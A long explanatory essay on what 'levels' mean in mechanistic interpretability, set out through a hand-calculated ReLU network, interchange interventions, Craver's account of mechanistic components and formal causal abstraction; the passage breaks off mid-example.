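# Levels of abstraction and levels of mechanism in the interpretation of neural networks

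## What do people mean by the "levels" of a neural network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers in the field examine and alter a network's internal parts, and they routinely rank what they find by level. A description of single neurons counts as low-level, a description of groups of neurons as higher, and a statement of the algorithm that the network runs as higher still. The word "level" covers several relations, and two of them matter most in arguments about what a network is doing. In abstraction, the higher-level description leaves out detail about a whole system but still gets its causal behaviour right. In composition, the lower-level item is a working part of the higher-level one.

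### The parts of a network

The smallest working piece of a neural network is the unit, or neuron. A unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a fixed number (a weight), adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The result is the unit's activation. Units sit in layers, and the activations of one layer feed the next. In most networks, a training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The finished network needs interpreting because nobody picked its weights.

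Most language models are transformers, a design with larger parts. Text enters as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). For each token, the model carries a running list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its results to that list. For the current token, an attention head computes how relevant each earlier token is and adds a mixture of information from those tokens, weighted by relevance. MLP layers consist of ordinary units like those above and process each token's list separately.

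A computational graph represents all this as nodes, one for each quantity or component, with an edge wherever one feeds into another. The analyst chooses how coarse the nodes are. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) want to use experiments to decide whether the pieces to study should be single activations, whole components such as attention heads, or directions in activation space.

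The activations of four units are the coordinates of a point in a four-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed weighted combination of the four units. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Many researchers look for features along directions rather than in single units, because a single unit often helps represent several concepts. Geiger and his co-authors think it is too restrictive to assume that directions will always suffice.

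### A network to calculate by hand

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network with four inputs, two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of four ReLU units each, and one output. Its designers chose the weights instead of training the network. Each input is restricted to 0 or 1, and the four inputs are read as two pairs of symbols, (X1, X2) and (X3, X4). The task is to determine whether the two pairs show the same relation, meaning that the symbols match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. An output of 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no".

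The first hidden layer has units H1 to H4, the second has units K1 to K4, and the output is Y. The table gives the sum each unit computes before ReLU and its activation on two inputs.

| Unit | Sum before ReLU | Activation on (1,0,0,1) | Activation on (1,0,0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | X1 − X2 | 1 | 1 |
| H2 | X2 − X1 | 0 | 0 |
| H3 | X3 − X4 | 0 | 0 |
| H4 | X4 − X3 | 1 | 0 |
| K1 | H1 + H2 − H3 − H4 | 0 | 1 |
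| K2 | H3 + H4 − H1 − H2 | 0 | 0 |
| K3 | H1 + H2 | 1 | 1 |
| K4 | H3 + H4 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | K1 + K2 − 0.99·K3 − 0.99·K4 | 0 ("yes") | 0.01 ("no") |

H1 is active only when the first pair is (1,0), and H2 only when it is (0,1). Neither unit alone is enough to tell whether the first pair differs, but their sum is 1 when the pair differs and 0 when it matches. The feature "the first pair differs" therefore lies along a direction in the first hidden layer. H3 and H4 treat the second pair the same way. In the next layer, K1 is 1 when only the first pair differs, K2 is 1 when only the second does, and K3 and K4 pass on the two sums.

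On (1,0,0,1) both pairs differ, so K1 and K2 are both 0. The output sum is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0, meaning "yes". On (1,0,0,0) only the first pair differs, so the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, meaning "no". The network is also correct on the other fourteen inputs. It would be correct without K3 and K4 too, giving 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no". Their only effect on the output is to shrink the "no" value from 1 to 0.01.

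The paper prints the last two output weights as +0.99, which looks like a misprint for −0.99. With +0.99, the outputs on the two inputs would be 1.98 and 1.99, and the network would answer "no" to both. The formula that *Causal Abstraction* gives for a larger version of the same network subtracts the corresponding terms.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, a structural function, which is a rule that determines the variable's value from the values of others. Causal-modelling papers often call this function a "mechanism", but philosophers of science use that word for parts organised to produce some phenomenon. The example network is already a causal model. It has thirteen variables, and the structural functions of its units are the sums in the table, each followed by ReLU.

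Geiger, Harding and Icard compare the network with a much smaller causal model, which has four inputs A1 to A4, two intermediate variables B1 and B2, and an output C. B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2 and 0 otherwise, and B2 compares A3 with A4 in the same way. C is 1 if B1 equals B2 and 0 otherwise. For the input (1,0,0,1), B1 and B2 are both 0, so C is 1.

An intervention overrides how a variable gets its value, for instance by fixing the value. If we keep the input at (1,0,0,1) and hold B2 at 1, then B1 and B2 differ, C drops to 0, and A3 and A4 no longer affect the result. Such interventions distinguish variables that affect the output from those that only vary with it.

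Researchers can fix a unit at any value, but the network's response is poor evidence about its normal operation if no permitted input produces that value, as with H4 at 50. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by using values the network produces on a permitted input. Researchers run the network on one input, record the activations of some part, then run it on another input with that part fixed at the recorded values. Many interpretability papers call this activation patching.

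For example, the units H3 and H4 are both 0 on the input (1,0,0,0). If we run the network on (1,0,0,1) with H3 and H4 fixed at 0, the second hidden layer becomes (1,0,1,0) and the output becomes 0.01. The answer switches to "no" even though the input still contains two differing pairs. Holding B2 at 1 had the same effect in the small model. When the network and the small model agree in this way across a whole range of matched interventions, the small model is an abstraction of the network.

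### Craver's three questions

The philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver argues in *Levels* (2015) that talk of levels requires only some items and a criterion for ranking them, so people use the same word for quite unrelated rankings. To find out which ranking a speaker has in mind, he asks what kind of thing the speaker is ranking, what makes one item higher than another, and what puts two items at the same level. Craver's examples come mostly from biology and neuroscience, but his questions also work well for distinguishing the ways interpretability researchers use the word, of which there are at least five.

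| Use of "level" | What it ranks | What makes an item higher | What puts two items at the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Parts of any kind | It is bigger | Similar size |
| Depth | Layers and their contents | It comes later in the computation | Same layer |
| Semantic generality | Features | It stands for a more general property | Similar generality, with no agreed measure |
| Abstraction | Descriptions of one whole system | It omits detail and keeps the causal behaviour right | Each is recoverable from the other |
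| Composition | What a whole does and what its parts do | The lower item is a working part of it | Nothing, beyond neither being part of the other |

Size is the easiest to mistake for composition, because a part is never bigger than its whole. But a smaller thing is not always part of a bigger one. In the example, the first hidden layer has four units, so it is bigger than the single unit K1, but K1 is not part of it. Even things with no connection to each other can be ranked by size, such as attention heads in two unrelated models.

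When people call the early layers of a network low-level, they usually mean depth. Craver finds the same usage in vision science, where the retina does the "lowest" processing, and he classes it as a causal ordering, in which the lower stage feeds the higher. H1 feeds K1 in this way. The network does not feed the small model with B1 and B2, because that model describes the same calculation rather than a later stage of it. Whether one level can cause changes in another therefore depends on which sense of "level" is meant. Earlier layers routinely cause changes in later ones. Craver also sees no obstacle to causation between things of different sizes (a five-millimetre louse can attach itself to a thirteen-metre whale), but he thinks it awkward at best between two descriptions of one system.

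Semantic generality often increases with depth, but the two are different properties. In the familiar picture of an image classifier, early layers respond to edges and later ones to whole objects. In the example network, however, the sum H1 + H2 in the first hidden layer and the unit K3 in the second both encode exactly whether the first pair differs, so they are equally general despite being a layer apart.

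Levels of abstraction rank descriptions of the same whole system by how much detail they include. Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a learning algorithm. "Stochastic gradient descent" names a broad procedure, Adam is a version of it that specifies a particular schedule for updating parameters, and a Python implementation of Adam must also specify a learning rate. Craver takes a similar view of the scheme that the vision scientist David Marr made famous, in which one asks what a system computes, by what algorithm, and on what hardware. For Craver, the three answers are "different ways of describing one and the same thing", and none is part of another.

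Composition relates a whole's activity to the activities of its working parts. Craver defends this sense of "level" under the name "levels of mechanisms". Of the five senses, it is the only one with no real criterion for when two items are on the same level. Craver offers only a negative condition, that things are not at different levels if neither is a component of the other. H1 and K3 meet that condition, so composition gives no reason to place K3 above H1, though depth does.

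### Where the uses run together

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define "level" more carefully than most. They warn that low-level explanations may be hard to turn into explanations at higher levels of abstraction. In a footnote, they explain that features are low-level compared with "higher-level abstractions like components or circuits which they may compose", where a circuit is a group of connected parts that together produce some behaviour. They are not referring to the semantic abstraction of features, in which some features, such as those at later layers, stand for higher-level concepts than others. This excludes both generality and depth from their sense of "level". But "compose" describes how parts make up a whole. A circuit made of ten features is bigger than any one of them, yet a description that lists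 all ten and their connections omits nothing about them. A more abstract description would have to be shorter, leave the features out, and still predict what happens under intervention. The main text also draws a comparison with the question of whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from those of particle physics, which uses levels to rank theories.

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) write in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that researchers can explain mechanisms at different levels of abstraction, such as "neurons, circuits, modules, representational trajectories". The first three run roughly in order of size, but they add in a footnote that levels of abstraction "are not to be equated with levels of physical organization", by which they mean scale in space and time. The two statements are compatible on a charitable reading.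 An account of how a language model retrieves a fact can describe the operations of whole modules without mentioning neurons. If it gets the causal behaviour right, it is an abstraction because it succeeds without that detail, not because modules are larger than neurons.

Vilas and colleagues also describe the move from studying neurons to studying directions in activation space as a switch in abstraction level. Whether it is one depends on what information the analyst discards. *Causal Abstraction* treats a reversible change of variables as staying at the same level of granularity, because it keeps every detail of the original. If we replace H1 and H2 in the example with their sum and difference, we can still recover both activations, so the new description is no higher than the old. If we then discard the difference, the description becomes more abstract, because we can no longer tell whether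 the original pair was (1,0) or (0,1). The later activations still come out right, because every unit in the second hidden layer depends on H1 and H2 only through their sum.

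## What makes one thing a lower-level component of another?

In the example network, the units H1 and H2 perform part of the comparison of the first pair of symbols. Craver's account of this relation, composition, grew out of the new mechanism, a movement in the philosophy of science. Its members think biologists often explain a phenomenon by showing how organised parts produce it.

### Working parts

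By the definition in *Top-down causation without top-down causes* (Craver and Bechtel, 2007), one thing is at a lower level than another exactly when it is a component of a mechanism by which the other does something. The components are the entities, such as cells, and their activities, such as firing, whose organisation makes the whole do that thing.

The definition always refers to an activity, so a thing has levels of mechanism only relative to something it does. For example, to list the working parts of a stopped clock, we have to imagine it running and ask which parts contribute.

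A component therefore has to be more than a piece of the whole. Craver gives the example of Eric, a member of a championship pool team. Eric's hair is part of Eric, and Eric is part of the team, but his hair is not part of the team, so a part of a part does not always seem to be a part of the whole. This problem does not arise if we consider activities instead. The contraction of Eric's arm muscles contributes to his shot, and the shot contributes to the victory, so the contraction is a component of the victory. His hair contributes to neither. Craver argues that if we keep only the parts that matter to the top-level activity, a component of a component is, at least in many contexts, a component of the whole.

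A mechanism also differs from a heap because rearranging its parts usually destroys what it does. The mass of a sand pile is the sum of the masses of its grains, and it stays the same if we rearrange them. Craver calls such a property an aggregate. If someone rearranged the cells of a hippocampus (a region of the brain) into a bust, its mass would not change, but it could no longer process information. Craver treats the difference as one of degree. Much of what brains do involves flows of ions, which are close to simple sums, and some of it depends on precise connections between cells.

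### From a maze to an ion channel

Craver's main example begins with an animal learning to run efficiently through a maze. Neuroscientists think the hippocampus is a component in this activity because it forms a map of locations and directions in the maze. One level down from the mapping, the synapses (connections) between the hippocampus's pyramidal cells change through long-term potentiation, in which a rapid burst of stimulation makes a synapse transmit more strongly afterwards. The NMDA receptors are one level further down. They are ion channels that open during the burst and help strengthen the synapse. An investigator could continue down to the chemistry of the receptor protein.

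This hierarchy traces a single chain of components down from the maze-learning. A particular pyramidal cell may contribute to only some of the hippocampus's activities. It is then at a lower level than those activities and has no level relative to the others.

### Mutual manipulability

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed a test for components, mutual manipulability. A part of a whole passes if experimenters can change the whole's activity by changing what the part does, and can also change what the part does by changing the whole's activity. Neuroscientists test the first direction by damaging or stimulating a brain region and observing the behaviour, and the second by giving people a task and recording which regions respond.

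Either direction alone would count too many things as components. Blood flow in the brain increases when someone performs a cognitive task, but preventing the increase does not stop the person from performing it, so Craver does not count the blood flow as a component. Damage to a part can also stop an activity even if the part only supplied a background condition. In Craver's version, passing in both directions establishes that a part is a component, and failing in both establishes that it is irrelevant. The test does not settle the status of a part that passes in only one direction.

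The top-down half of the test has caused the most trouble. Craver took his notion of an intervention from James Woodward's theory of causation, in which an ideal intervention on one variable with respect to a second must affect the second only by way of the first. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that nobody can intervene on a whole in this way with respect to its parts, because the whole's behaviour cannot change unless the behaviour of some part changes too. If an intervention changes one by way of the other, the whole and the part are cause and effect, which most new mechanists deny. If it changes them by separate routes, it is not an ideal intervention on the whole.

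Their example is the Mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. A touch causes both the folding and the release of potassium ions by cells at the base of the leaves, so it does not qualify as an intervention on the folding with respect to the cells. The same goes for any other cause of the folding. If a part must pass the test to be a component, as Baumgartner and Gebharter read Craver, then nothing is a component. If passing is merely sufficient, as Craver says he meant, this does not refute the test, but no part can ever pass it.

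Baumgartner and Gebharter repair the test by loosening the definition of an intervention so that the touch counts. They call an intervention that acts along several routes "fat-handed". They also require that a cause can change strictly before its effect, which stops wholes and parts from counting as causes of each other. But a common cause would make the leaves and the cells vary together even if the cells played no part in producing the movement. They therefore ask experimenters to keep looking for causes of the movement and to check whether each one also changes something in the cells. If the cells and the movement merely shared some causes, a cause of the movement alone ought to turn up eventually. If none does, the best explanation is that the cells' behaviour is part of the movement. They accept that this evidence is inductive and can mislead. The later No De-Coupling account keeps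 this idea. Şerban and Holm's *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments* describes it as positing constitution because that best explains why nobody can break the link between a whole and its components.

### The revised test

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, respond by giving up interventions on the whole. They treat an activity as a process that runs from a starting condition to an end condition, and experimenters intervene on the starting condition. Their example is a roundworm that backs away from a tap on the head. To find out whether a touch neuron called ALML is a component of this response, experimenters would need three results:

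1. When they tap the head and the worm backs away, the neuron fires.
2. When they tap the head while silencing the neuron, the worm fails to back away or does so differently.
3. When they stimulate the neuron directly, the worm backs away.

These are ordinary causal experiments. Together they show that the neuron's firing lies causally between the tap and the retreat. According to Craver and colleagues, this is what makes it a component.

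Craver and his co-authors add a matching condition. The activity that experimenters produce in the ALML neuron must be of the same kind as the activity that a tap produces, and the two ranges of values must overlap. Extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but brushing the worm with a hair cannot, so a result that depends on extreme stimulation is weak evidence about the response to touch. They admit that they cannot yet state the condition precisely.

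Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, reply that the new test abandons the purposes of the old one. Under the new test, the neuron's firing depends on the tap and the retreat depends on the firing. This is one-way causation, so explaining something by its components becomes a kind of causal explanation. They also point out that if the phenomenon is the way the retreat depends on the tap, tapping the worm does not alter it. Altering it would take something like rewiring the worm's brain. These objections matter a good deal to philosophers who want constitution to be a separate kind of explanation, but less to someone who wants to know what the neuron does, since the firing is part of the process even if all the evidence for that is causal.

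Their other complaint, which matters more in practice, is that the new test can show that a part is a component but never that it is not one. Craver and his co-authors accept that real components sometimes fail the test. For example, either kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood on its own, so removing one does not change that concentration. An experimenter who silences a part and sees no change therefore cannot conclude that the part was doing nothing.

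### What the definition implies about levels

On Craver's account, levels of mechanism are local, meaning that they exist only within the hierarchy for a particular activity. A cell in the hippocampus is not at a lower level than a kidney, because it does nothing for the kidney. A cell is at a lower level than an organ only if it helps to run that organ. By the same reasoning, a neuron in a language model is at a lower level than a layer's activity only if it contributes to that activity.

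Because levels are local, Craver applies his negative condition for being at the same level only to components of the same mechanism. He considers this condition so weak that being at the same level has no significance. There is also no fixed number of levels, so researchers have to discover how many there are for each phenomenon by finding out which components matter. The hierarchy for spatial memory need not match the one for vision or circulation.

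Levels of mechanism also differ from Marr's levels, which Craver reads as levels of realisation, in which an algorithm realises a computation and hardware realises the algorithm. Realisation relates two descriptions of the same whole system, whereas composition relates a whole to one of its parts. A part can lack powers that the whole has, as when a table weighs ten kilograms although none of its molecules does. A part's behaviour also does not determine what the whole does, since a single kidney can go on working as before while the body's overall regulation changes. The complete set of organised parts does determine the whole's behaviour, so it can realise that behaviour when no single component can.

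### Can a whole act on its parts?

Craver and Bechtel deny that there is causation between levels of mechanism, because a cause must be distinct from its effect and a whole is not distinct from its parts. They borrow an example from the philosopher David Lewis: saying a whole sentence does not cause someone to say its first half. They add that causation usually runs in one direction, whereas a mechanism and its components depend on each other, because a change in the whole's activity is a change in at least some of the parts.

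Craver and Bechtel try to explain why people still say that wholes affect their parts. In their example, a man called Hal starts a tennis match and his muscle cells soon take up more glucose, as if the activity of the whole man had changed his cells. But playing tennis consists partly of nerve signals reaching the muscles. Those signals make the muscle cells use up their immediate store of energy, and the products of that reaction speed up the breakdown of glucose. Each cause acts on something at its own level, and the only relation between levels is that the nerve signals are part of playing tennis. Craver and Bechtel call the result a mechanistically mediated effect. They do not claim that their argument is decisive, since someone could widen the concept of causation to cover these cases.

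Amin (2024), in *The Philosopher's Error*, argues that the concept does not need widening. He relies on Lauren Ross's work on constraints, which limit or shape a process without setting it off. On an interventionist view, a constraint is a cause if changing it changes the outcome, as moving a riverbank changes the river's flow. Amin's main case is the brain's structural connectome, its physical wiring. Weninger and colleagues compared a model of this wiring with a randomised version that kept the same overall connection statistics. The real wiring needed less energy to move between brain states, and the difference was greatest for reaching statistically rare states. Amin concludes that the wiring, as a higher-level entity, causally influences the mechanisms that make it up.

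The comparison is good evidence that the wiring makes a difference, but it is less clear that this is a whole acting on its parts. Amin himself says that constraints are external to the processes they limit. If the wiring is external to the changes of brain state, those changes are not parts of it. Craver could also reply that the wiring is the organisation of the components, which his account already includes in the mechanism. Similarly, the weights of a neural network stay fixed while it runs and shape every activation, but that makes them features of the mechanism rather than a higher level acting on the units.

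### Which parts are the right ones?

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, objects that Craver's account does not tell us how to divide a system into parts. Her example is a neuron that releases neurotransmitters at one end when neurotransmitters reach it at the other. Textbooks explain this by describing receptors, channels, membranes and ions. Franklin-Hall invents an alternative explanation that cuts the neuron crosswise into four chunks. Exposure to neurotransmitters changes the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the last chunk releases neurotransmitters. This explanation is true and describes real causes, but no neuroscientist would regard it as a good one.

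The quarter-neurons nevertheless pass the test of mutual manipulability. Changing the input to a chunk can change the neuron's output, and exposing the whole neuron to neurotransmitters changes what each chunk does. The chunks seem to pass the revised test too, because each lies causally between the exposure and the release. Franklin-Hall finds that Craver's other requirements do not exclude the chunks either. Different instruments can detect their properties, researchers can use the chunks to affect other things, they exist in healthy neurons, and the properties that matter are as stable as the neuron's own behaviour. She thinks that defining good parts as the ones scientists recognise would only report scientific practice without explaining it.

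Her objection also affects levels. New mechanists often advise explaining a phenomenon in terms of the components one level down. The parts one level down are the immediate components, so the advice has no clear meaning until someone says which parts are components.

Craver says that biologists divide systems at causal interfaces, where a subsystem works more or less independently of its surroundings. This criterion favours organs over arbitrary slices of an animal. It may help less with trained neural networks, in which every unit of one layer commonly feeds every unit of the next, so clear boundaries can be hard to find.

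### Components in the example network

On the way to its final answer, the example network computes whether the first pair of symbols matches. To find the components of this activity, we have to say where it begins and ends. We take it to begin when the inputs X1 and X2 take their values, and to end with the activation of K3, which is 0 if the pair matches and 1 if it doesn't.

For H1, we would run the three experiments of the revised test as follows:

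1. Change the first pair from (0,0) to (1,0). H1 goes from 0 to 1, and so does K3.
2. Set the first pair to (1,0) and hold H1 at 0. K3 falls to 0, the value for a matching pair.
3. Set the first pair to (0,0) and hold H1 at 1. K3 rises to 1, the value for a differing pair.

H1 passes, and H2 passes the same experiments with (0,1) in place of (1,0). The choice of input matters in the second experiment, because H1 is already 0 when the first pair is (0,1), so holding it at 0 has no effect.

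The values 0 and 1 also satisfy the matching condition, because H1 takes both in normal operation. Holding H1 at 50 would violate it. An interchange intervention avoids such values, but it can still produce an abnormal combination. If we hold H1 at 1 while the first pair is (0,1), H1 and H2 are both active and K3 becomes 2, which no permitted input can produce.

The other units give different results:

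| Units | Change with the first pair? | Does holding them at another value change K3? | Component of this activity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1, H2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| H3, H4, K4 | No | No | No |
| K1, K2, Y | Yes | No | No, though Craver's 2007 test gives no verdict |

Whether H4 is a component depends on the chosen activity. Holding H4 at 0 on the input (1,0,0,1) switches the final answer, as the earlier interchange intervention did, but K3 stays at 1. H4 is therefore a component in comparing the two pairs but not in comparing the symbols of the first pair. Under the revised test, the experiments alone could not rule H4 out as a component in the first-pair comparison, but we can rule it out from the weights, because no path leads from X1 or X2 to H4 or from H4 to K3.

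K1 shows the same dependence. Suppose we hold the second pair at (0,0) and let the activity end at Y, so that the final answer is "yes" exactly when the first pair matches. On (1,0,0,0), holding K1 at 0 changes the answer from "no" to "yes", and on (0,0,0,0), holding it at 1 changes the answer from "yes" to "no". K1 is therefore a component in this case. If we hold the second pair at (1,0) instead, K1 stays at 0 whatever the first pair is, and K2 carries the result.

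Franklin-Hall's problem appears here too. Treated as a single part, H1 and H3 pass all three experiments, even though H3 has nothing to do with the first pair. We can exclude this part by testing H3 separately, or by noting that H1 and H2 receive input only from X1 and X2, which makes a natural boundary around them. Neither method settles whether H1 and H2 are two components of the activity, which would mean one level below it, or one component with two components of its own, which would mean two levels.

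## What makes one description an abstraction of another?

Researchers who study causal models have mathematically defined abstraction, the other main sense of "level". Such a definition is most clearly needed when a simpler description fails.

Doctors once treated total blood cholesterol as an important variable in heart disease, but experiments with diets that raised or lowered it gave conflicting results. Some found that higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease, and others found that it increased it. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, trace the conflict to the use of total cholesterol as a single variable. It is the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol, which have opposite effects on the disease, so a diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can increase the total by the same amount but move the risk in opposite directions.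 Raising total cholesterol therefore has no single effect on heart disease, and a causal model that contains only those two variables cannot predict the results of both diets.

### Two routes to the same state

To separate good simplifications from bad ones, Rubenstein and colleagues defined an exact transformation between two causal models. It uses two maps. The state map, written τ (tau), takes a complete state of the low-level model, meaning a value for every variable, and returns a complete state of the high-level model. The intervention map, written ω (omega), takes an intervention on the low-level model and returns an intervention on the high-level one. For a low-level model L, a high-level model H and an intervention i on L, the condition is:

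τ(state of L under i) = state of H under ω(i)

On the left, we intervene on the low-level model, run it, and translate the resulting state into a high-level state. On the right, we translate the intervention into a high-level one and run the high-level model with it. H is an exact transformation of L if both routes end in the same state for every intervention that ω covers. Mathematicians draw the two routes as a square of arrows and say that the diagram "commutes".

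The definition also requires ω to give every intervention on the high-level model at least one counterpart on the low-level model, so that every high-level change people reason about can be brought about at the low level. The map must also preserve the ordering of interventions by inclusion. Removing two light bulbs from a room includes removing one of them, so the counterpart of removing both must include the counterpart of removing the one.

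Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that this definition is too permissive. Rubenstein and colleagues wrote it for models with random variation, in which the two routes must give the same probability distribution, and a convenient choice of distribution can hide important differences. Choosing ω separately from τ can hide others. Beckers and Halpern therefore propose a series of stricter definitions, which first require the condition to hold for every distribution, then let τ determine ω, and then consider all potential interventions instead of a chosen list. The strictest, constructive abstraction, also restricts how the variables of the two models correspond.

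*Causal Abstraction* gives the theory the form interpretability researchers now use. Geiger and his co-authors leave out probability because a network's input determines its activations. They also allow more kinds of intervention and let both maps be partial, so a map may be undefined for some states or interventions.

### Grouping the variables

In a constructive abstraction, each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, and the groups do not overlap. Low-level variables with no high-level counterpart go into a leftover group. For each of the other groups, a map converts the values of its variables into a value of the corresponding high-level variable. Together, these maps determine τ and ω. The high-level model is a constructive abstraction if τ and ω satisfy the condition for an exact transformation. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes this as perhaps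 the paradigmatic notion of causal abstraction, and as particularly useful for AI models.

Grouping low-level variables limits which interventions a high-level model can represent, as an example from Beckers and Halpern shows. Ninety-nine people vote on a proposition after a campaign that can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and the members of each group respond to the advertisements in the same way. A high-level model can replace the 99 votes with three group totals and still predict the effect of running an advertisement. But an intervention that makes voter 3 vote in favour has no clear high-level counterpart, because the group's total still depends on the other 32 voters. The simplification works because the model allows interventions on the advertisements but not on single voters.

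*Causal Abstraction* breaks the step from the low-level model to the high-level one into three operations:

- Dropping variables (marginalisation) removes some variables and connects their causes directly to their effects.
- Merging variables turns a group into a single variable, whose value is the full list of the members' values.
- Merging values treats several values of one variable as the same value.

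Merging variables loses nothing, because the new variable still records the value of every member. Merging values is safe only if the distinctions it removes don't affect anything else in the high-level model. The paper illustrates why merging values is useful with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. The better description merges the shades into "red". The mistake in the cholesterol case was also in merging values, because adding LDL to HDL treated combinations with opposite effects as the same.

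### From thirteen variables to three gates

The small model has three gates: B1 tests whether the first pair is equal, B2 tests whether the second pair is equal, and C tests whether B1 and B2 give the same result. Geiger, Harding and Icard pair each input of the example network with an input of the small model, the units H1 and H2 with B1, H3 and H4 with B2, and the output Y with C. They put the four K units in the leftover group.

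We can now carry out the three operations on the network.

1. We drop K1 to K4. If S1 stands for H1 + H2 and S2 for H3 + H4, the output becomes the size of the difference between S1 and S2, minus 0.99 × (S1 + S2), with negative results turned into 0.
2. We merge H1 and H2 into one variable, whose possible values on the permitted inputs are (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). We merge H3 and H4 in the same way.
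3. We merge values. (0,0) becomes 1, for "same", and both (1,0) and (0,1) become 0, for "different". An output of 0 becomes C = 1, and an output of 0.01 becomes C = 0.

Merging (1,0) with (0,1) is safe because the network's later units depend only on the sum of H1 and H2.

We can test the result on the input (1,0,0,1), in which both pairs differ. The first hidden layer is (1,0,0,1) and the output is 0, "yes". If we now set H1 and H2 to 0, the value both take when the first two inputs match, H3 and H4 stay at 0 and 1. K1 receives 0 − 1 = −1 and stays at 0, K2 becomes 1, K3 becomes 0 and K4 stays at 1. The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, "no". The corresponding intervention on the algorithm holds B1 at 1 while B2 remains 0, so the two gates disagree and C is 0, which also means "no".

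One successful interchange intervention proves little, and there are many to check. With 16 inputs, there are 256 ways to pair an input with a second input that supplies the first group's values, another 256 for the second group, and 4,096 ways to replace both groups' values from separate inputs. But each intervention leaves S1 and S2 at 0 or 1, and the output depends only on S1 and S2, so four cases cover them all.

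| S1 | S2 | Network output Y | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 ("yes") | 1 | 1 | 1 ("yes") |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 ("no") | 0 | 1 | 0 ("no") |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 ("no") | 1 | 0 | 0 ("no") |
| 1 | 1 | 0 ("yes") | 0 | 0 | 1 ("yes") |

The answers agree in every row, so the three-gate algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

### Why the state map has gaps

Geiger, Harding and Icard write the map for the first group as a test of whether H1 and H2 are equal. This test is right for every value the permitted inputs produce. But an experimenter could set both units to 1, which no input does. The test would then return "same", and if the second pair also matched, the algorithm would answer "yes". The network's output, however, would be 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means "no".

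We could repair that case by labelling (1,1) as "different", but for some values no label works. Suppose we hold H1 at 200 and H2 at 0. If the second pair matches, the output is 200 − 198 = 2, "no", so the first pair has to count as different. If the second pair differs, K1 is 199, K3 is 200 and K4 is 1, and the output is 199 − 198 − 0.99 = 0.01, also "no", so the first pair has to count as the same. Whatever value of B1 we assign to 200, the algorithm gets one case wrong.

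The state map is partial for this reason. *Causal Abstraction* fills it in by running the network and the algorithm on the same input and mapping the group's activations to the value that the high-level variable takes. The map has no value for activations that no input produces. If two inputs produce the same activations but different high-level values, this method fails and the proposed grouping does not give an abstraction.

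The intervention map ω also leaves some interventions out. Holding H1 at 0 and leaving H2 free makes a first pair of (1,0) look like a match but changes nothing when the pair is (0,1). No single value of B1 has both effects, so this intervention has no counterpart in the algorithm. In a constructive abstraction, ω covers only interventions on whole groups. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, it always covers the interchange interventions on those groups, because they use only values that occur in normal operation. But the abstraction doesn't guarantee how the network behaves when someone sets its units to values outside their usual range.

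### Measuring how well an algorithm fits

The condition for an exact transformation either holds or fails, and networks trained on complicated tasks rarely meet it. Researchers therefore use interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions on which the network and the algorithm give matching outputs. If each intervention takes its replacement values from the input the network is already processing, nothing changes, and IIA is how often the network's answers match the algorithm's.

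A network can therefore solve a task perfectly and still have a low IIA for a particular grouping. Suppose we match B1 with H1 alone and put H2 in the leftover group. H1 is 0 when the first pair is (0,0) and also when it is (0,1), so 0 would have to mean both "same" and "different". To calculate the IIA, we combine each of the four possible original first pairs with each of the four that can supply the replacement, which gives 16 cases. If the replacement comes from (0,1), the first pair should count as different, but H1 becomes 0, so the network registers a difference only if the original pair was also (0,1). That gives three errors. If the replacement comes from (0,0) or (1,1), the first pair should count as the same, but an original pair of (0,1) leaves H2 at 1, which adds two errors. The IIA is 11/16, or about 69%, although the network answers all sixteen inputs correctly. The proper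 grouping gives an IIA of 100%.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) takes a perfect IIA for all variables to indicate that "all possible interventions" have the same effect in both models. This is true only if "possible" means the interventions the score covers. The example network has an IIA of 100% and still departs from the algorithm when we hold H1 at 200. IIA also compares only outputs, whereas the exact condition compares complete states, including intermediate variables.

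### Information spread over many units

The designers of the example network gave each comparison its own pair of units, but training need not produce this arrangement. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, explain that a trained network usually represents a concept as a pattern across many units. These patterns can overlap, which can allow a network to represent more features than it has units, though with some interference between them. If two concepts share the same units, no division of the units into groups can separate them.

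Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem in a network with two inputs and two hidden units. It should answer "true" only if both inputs are 1. Its hidden units compute

- H1 = 0.94·X1 − 0.34·X2
- H2 = 0.34·X1 + 0.94·X2

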